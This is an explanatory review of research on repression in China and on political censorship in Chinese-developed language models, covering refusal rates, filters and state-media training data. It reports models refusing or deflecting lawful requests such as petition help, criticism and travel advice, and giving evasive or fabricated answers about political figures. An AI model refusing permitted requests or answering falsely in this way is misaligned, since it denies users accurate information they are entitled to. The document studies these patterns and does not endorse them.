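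However, open repression did not backfire in this experiment. Support for the critic was about one point lower with the political charge than with no punishment, and a nonpolitical charge lowered it by at most another 0.4 points. Most of the drop therefore came from the criminal conviction itself. The authors suggest that making any act a crime makes it seem immoral.

They also predicted that disguised repression would make other critics more cautious, especially those with looser moral standards, who might have something to hide. The evidence is thin. Among respondents who said they criticized policies online, the prostitution charge made those with looser standards more likely to reject criticism of the government, but the tax charge had no clear effect. They call these findings suggestive.

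To see whether the pattern holds outside a survey, Pan and colleagues studied the Chinese government's crackdown on online critics between August and December 2013. They collected about 13.7 million Weibo posts, from late 2009 to early 2014, that mentioned 28 critics arrested during or shortly before the crackdown. Before the arrests, users had mentioned the 11 critics who faced nonpolitical charges far more often than the 17 who faced political ones, which fits the prediction that governments use disguised repression against influential people.

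A language model then classified each post as for, against or neutral toward the critic. For critics facing nonpolitical charges, the share of supportive posts fell from 40% to 28% after the arrest, and the share of hostile posts rose from 16% to 51%. For critics facing political charges, the supportive share rose from 42% to 58% and the hostile share fell from 21% to 19%. Posts about critics facing nonpolitical charges were also less likely to call for their release.

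The Weibo comparison cannot show that the charges caused these changes, and the paper doesn't use it for that purpose. The government chose whom to charge and which charges to bring, and a celebrity with millions of followers has a different audience from an activist known mostly to supporters. Censors may also have removed some posts before the data provider collected them.

The line between political and nonpolitical charges is also sometimes blurred. The nonpolitical group includes two men accused of profiting from spreading rumors, which is close to the "harmful information" charge that the experiment treats as political. The case of Charles Xue, an investor with more than 10 million followers whom the police accused of soliciting prostitutes, is a much clearer example of a nonpolitical charge.

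### Self-censored answers

All of these studies depend on Chinese citizens telling a stranger what they think, but according to Xu's own theory, they hide their views. Researchers who ask them about repression therefore face a version of the ruler's vertical information problem.

To encourage candid answers, Xu used anonymous paper forms, kept his assistants at a distance while students wrote, and asked about a university instead of the government. Pan and colleagues reminded a random half of their respondents that the survey was anonymous, and the reminder did not change the answers. They take this as a sign that people were not hiding their views. But people who distrust a survey have little reason to believe its promise of anonymity, so the result could have been the same if respondents were hiding their views out of fear.

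Chen and Zhan measured how much more often each person avoided sensitive questions than harmless ones, and accounting for this barely changed their results. The measure does not detect people who give a safe answer they don't believe.

Experiments partly protect against exaggerated support for the government because they compare groups. The exaggeration cancels out if it is the same in every group, but not if one group's scenario is more frightening than another's. In that case, interpreting the result depends on which group is likely to exaggerate more.

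In the social credit study and in Chen and Zhan's experiments, people who had just read about repression had the most reason to express support for safety's sake. The support they expressed still fell, so the true drop may be larger. In the disguised repression study, respondents who read about a prison sentence for political speech had the most reason to hide any sympathy for the critic. They were still more willing to express solidarity than those who read about tax evasion or prostitution, so fear is unlikely to explain that difference. Fear could explain some of the much bigger gap in support between respondents who read about the political charge and those who read about no punishment.

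Overall levels of support are not protected in this way, because there is no second group to compare them with. Fear could therefore inflate the share of citizens who approve of social credit, or the average rating of 7.5 out of 10 that respondents gave to the reasonableness of the critic's arrest. None of these studies can measure by how much.

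## Political censorship in Chinese language models

People in China may hide their opinions from a researcher because they fear the state. Companies that run chatbots there also have reason to be cautious, since regulators can fine them or shut them down over what the chatbots write. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2026), Pan and Xu looked for signs of this pressure by comparing the answers of large language models developed in China with those of models developed elsewhere.

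They define censorship as content restrictions that a government requires companies to carry out. This definition excludes bias that a model picks up from its training data. If censors have deleted most accounts of a protest from the Chinese internet, a model trained on the remaining text may generate little information about it, even though its developer has blocked nothing. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call this effect "censorship bias" in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* and report evidence of it in every model they evaluated.

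The state is ultimately responsible for both, but only censorship in Pan and Xu's sense requires the developer to withhold information. The two can look the same from the outside. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) compared 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They use "censorship" more loosely because it is often impossible to tell whether an omission was deliberate.

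### Delegated censorship

The Chinese government relied on companies to censor the internet long before chatbots existed. Platforms monitor users' posts and delete prohibited ones, and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), monitors the platforms. Under this system of delegated censorship, the state sets the restrictions and companies enforce them.

In the summer of 2023, the government extended the arrangement to AI with its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Pan and Xu write that the Measures, much like AI rules in other countries, aim to encourage innovation while protecting privacy and public safety. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (2025), which compares Chinese and Western chatbots, describes the Chinese government as believing that a technology must be "tamed" before it can be productive.

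Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bars it from producing content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies must pass a security assessment before launch, register their algorithms, use lawful training data, and prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models. Those that break the rules face penalties under China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

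Pan and Xu write that every model from China needs government approval before release, but Article 17, as they quote it, requires assessment and filing only for services offered to the public that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. The CAC counted 238 services that completed the filing in 2024, and CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* gives a total of 611 by November 2025.

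The CAC also checks what companies do after they launch their models. In a campaign from April to July 2025, it had companies change their models to restrict politically sensitive content. It reported that one developer, BaiChuan, had adopted strict standards for collecting web data, and that other companies had become more accurate at blocking political and pornographic material. These reports are good evidence that the government wants political filtering and that companies respond, but they don't show how much of a particular model's behavior comes from the rules.

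### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, all of the form "Please tell me about" a person, event, law or organization. They drew the topics from events that the government had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it banned the whole site in 2015. The topics include the man who faced the tanks at Tiananmen Square and a 2011 boycott of *Kung Fu Panda 2*. Two questions cover subjects of Xu's earlier research, social credit and the use of big data for surveillance.

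They tested eight models from 2023 and 2025 in both Chinese and English, and a ninth, Baidu's Ernie Bot, only in Chinese. Each model generally received the full set of questions in 100 separate conversations, in a new random order each time. A reply counted as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with human and AI judgments more than 90% of the time.

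The table shows the results for questions in Chinese. It averages the figures that Pan and Xu give in their supplement for different temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. Pan and Xu left the Llama models out of the accuracy test because the models sometimes answered in English.

| Model | Refusal rate | Average length (characters) | Average length without refusals | Completely inaccurate |
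|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Developed in China* | | | | |
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60.2% | 172 | 337 | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36.5% | 272 | 406 | 22.0% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 31.9% | 182 | 247 | 17.7% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 9.9% | 422 | 447 | 8.6% |
| *Developed in the United States* | | | | |
| Llama 2, uncensored (2023) | 2.8% | 319 | 328 | – |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.0% | 382 | 386 | 10.4% |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 1.3% | 315 | 318 | – |
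| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 0% | 516 | 516 | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 0% | 981 | 982 | 7.9% |

The clearest result is the difference in refusal rates. ChatGLM refused least often of the Chinese models, but still more than three times as often as any American one. CEIAS gives the Chinese range as 30 to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM. BaiChuan refused most often on questions about democratic movements, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, followed by ethnic issues and protests. It rarely refused questions about historical events or Chinese leaders. The order was similar for the other Chinese models.

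Response length provides less evidence of censorship. The Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, partly because refusals are short. Pan and Xu report that a gap remains when refusals are excluded, but GPT-4o, whose answers run to nearly 1,000 characters, accounts for most of it. ChatGLM and DeepSeek wrote more than GPT-4 when they did answer.

The accuracy results are also mixed. An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it missed the key components of a correct one. Only DeepSeek and Ernie Bot had significantly higher rates of such answers than GPT-3.5. However, models that seldom answer have few chances to be wrong. If the rates are shares of all replies, as they appear to be, about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate, as were about a third of DeepSeek's.

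Pan and Xu found three kinds of inaccurate answer:

- **Refutation** disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China indicated he was a democracy activist.
- **Avoidance** leaves out the main facts. Asked about internet censorship, a model wrote that the government manages the internet lawfully to create a clean space, and did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.
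- **Fabrication** replaces the facts with false ones. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The first two answers resemble official language, but the third could be an ordinary hallucination by a model with little information about Liu. Pan and Xu acknowledge that either censorship or hallucination can cause complete inaccuracy. Noels and colleagues exclude hallucinations from their measure of censorship because developers are unlikely to cause them on purpose.

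### Rival explanations

Chinese models may refuse more often because their developers train them on different text. To test this, Pan and Xu compared each model's refusals in Chinese and English. If training on the Chinese-language internet explained the whole gap, Chinese models should refuse far less in English. All the models refused more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Chinese-language text therefore cannot explain the whole gap. The comparison would not detect whether a company had removed sensitive material in every language before training, as the rules on lawful data might lead it to do.

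Chinese companies may also have less computing power, or customers who want different things from a chatbot. If either explained the refusals, their models should do badly on harmless questions too. Pan and Xu chose 30 less sensitive questions, including ones on Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and George Orwell's *1984*. The Chinese models refused these much less often, at rates much closer to those of the other models. This is strong evidence against a general lack of ability or a general reluctance to answer.

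Better performance on the 30 less-sensitive questions is weaker evidence against missing data, because gaps in the training text also cluster on sensitive topics. Pan and Xu checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information about the less-sensitive topics they chose. A model trained only on censored text, with no filter, should therefore also do better on these questions than on the rest. The refusal measure doesn't separate filtering from missing data either, since it counts both "I do not know" and "I cannot" as refusals.

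The third comparison is between Chinese models released before and after the Measures took effect on August 15, 2023. The tested version of ChatGLM, the only earlier one, refused far less often than the three later models. The non-Chinese models changed little over the same period. This is consistent with the rules having increased censorship, but it depends on a single early model, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could explain its openness. Unlike Xu's Golden Shield research, which followed hundreds of counties before and after they received cameras, this study had no model that could be observed both before and after the rules.

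Pan and Xu say that their study doesn't establish a causal link between regulation and the models' behavior. They also warn that wording matters. Their question about Ai Weiwei calls him a "pro-democracy activist", and a model might respond differently to a question about him as an artist. They accessed the models through the interface for software developers, and ordinary users may encounter further restrictions in a chatbot app. Ernie Bot, for example, responded to some questions by suggesting a new topic and then erased the conversation.

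### Filters around the model

Ordinary users do encounter such restrictions, which are the best evidence that companies censor deliberately. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the chat services of Baidu, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026. In March 2025 they entered 80 sensitive questions five times each, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. They also recorded the data each service sent to their computers, to compare it with what appeared on the screen.

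The services blocked some questions before the model began to answer. In other cases, the model wrote part or all of an answer before a separate filter removed it. When the researchers asked Qwen in English who the leader of China was, the server sent the correct answer, Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a content security warning. Missing training data cannot explain why a service withdraws a correct answer.

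Ablove and colleagues argue that companies need these filters because training a model to refuse is too unreliable to meet strict legal requirements. Four of the services had input filters that consistently blocked the same questions. Output filters were less consistent, blocking answers to 349 questions in at least one of the five tests but to only 29 in all five.

The services also differed greatly. In simplified Chinese, Baidu blocked 61 of the 80 questions at least once, Kimi 39, DeepSeek 30, Qwen 24 and Doubao 5. The numbers in English were similar but somewhat lower, which matches Pan and Xu's finding that language matters less than where a model comes from. The researchers counted only blocks by external filters, not refusals or evasions by the model itself, so a service with a low count may still not answer freely.

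### Newer models

Newer models than those in Pan and Xu's study show similar patterns. For *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models in English to write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial political facts and 50 factual claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the uncontroversial requests and 18% of the critical ones. The rates were 96% and 41% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 88% and 24% for Kimi K3. Kimi's provider rejected 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could respond, so restrictions outside the model can affect developers as well as app users.

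GLM 5.2 hardly changed, going from 99% to 92%. It belongs to the same model family as ChatGLM, the least restrictive Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study, but it came out years after the Measures took effect. Writing a post is a different task from answering a question, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that ChatGLM's low refusal rate may have had more to do with its developer than with its release date.

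Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found a better way to separate political restrictions from missing knowledge. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organizing a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in a fictional place. Helping with a petition doesn't require knowledge of a censored event, so gaps in factual knowledge are unlikely to explain the difference. The models may still have learned the pattern from their training text, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that regulation caused it.

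The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organizing people. For requests that supported the government, refusals rose from 24% for statements of opinion to 54% for mobilization. For requests that opposed it, they rose from 42% to 66%. In 2013, Pan, Gary King and Margaret Roberts had found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors allowed much criticism of the government but suppressed posts that could lead to collective action. The models were less selective and refused many requests that only expressed criticism. When asked to classify the requests, three of the models nearly always distinguished criticism from mobilization correctly, so misclassification does not explain their refusals.

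When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models often deflected requests without openly refusing them, by sending the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified advice. These deflections made up 23% of the answers to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. Pan and Xu's refusal measure would not count a long deflection as a refusal, although their accuracy measure might detect it. Their refusal rates may therefore understate how often a model withholds information, especially in Chinese.

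In a separate test, Liu and colleagues asked whether the gap between Chinese and American models was larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. It was about 18 percentage points larger overall, but the difference was not statistically significant and, with only eight models, could easily be due to chance. The result does not contradict Pan and Xu's, because the political requests concerned election manipulation, coups and similar abuses, which a model from any country might refuse.

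### State media and Western models

Chinese state influence also extends to the American models in these comparisons. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large open collection of training text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found substantial overlap with these articles in more than 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

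To test how such text affects a model, they trained Llama 2 further on different kinds of Chinese documents. After it was trained on 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, so training on Chinese text doesn't fully explain the result.

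Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in Chinese and English. The *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the Chinese answer was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional.

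Pan and Xu also tested GPT-3.5, which refused none of their questions in Chinese. State media can therefore make a model's answers more favorable to the government without making it refuse. This supports Pan and Xu's decision to treat censorship separately from inherited bias, at least for refusals. It also makes an American model a poor standard of neutrality for comparing the content of answers.

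Western models sometimes refuse political requests too. Osmonbekov describes a test of ten commercial models, most of them American, by Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for criticism involving five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, and 14% of those involving five freer countries. Two American models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none. Some of the others cited local laws against insulting a ruler, although the researchers were in Australia. A refusal to criticize Xi Jinping therefore does not by itself show that Chinese regulation is responsible.

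### Spread through other products

Pan and Xu are mainly concerned about access to information, and they expect censorship to matter most for people who know little about a topic and ask a chatbot for basic facts. Someone who opens a blocked website can see that it is blocked, but a chatbot usually gives some reply, such as an apology or a false statement, so the user may not notice missing information. The restrictions can also affect questions with no obvious political content. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

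They also warn that foreign companies could spread the censorship unintentionally by building products on Chinese models. They give the example of GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists that is based on Alibaba's Qwen and has raised such concerns. Ablove and colleagues note that the open-source versions of the models lack the filters used in chat services. Restrictions learned in training, however, remain in a downloaded copy. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* describes such restrictions in Qwen, including on Tiananmen Square. The restrictions may also pass to a new model trained only on a Chinese model's answers, according to research described in Staunstrup's (2026) *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, an article on a Swedish business news site.

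Staunstrup says American AI companies increasingly build on open Chinese models to save money and time, and calls the issue politically charged in Washington. The trend makes Pan and Xu's warning more relevant, but it is not evidence that these companies' products censor anything. Users may rarely ask a coding tool about Chinese politics, and a company can retrain a downloaded model or add information from other sources.
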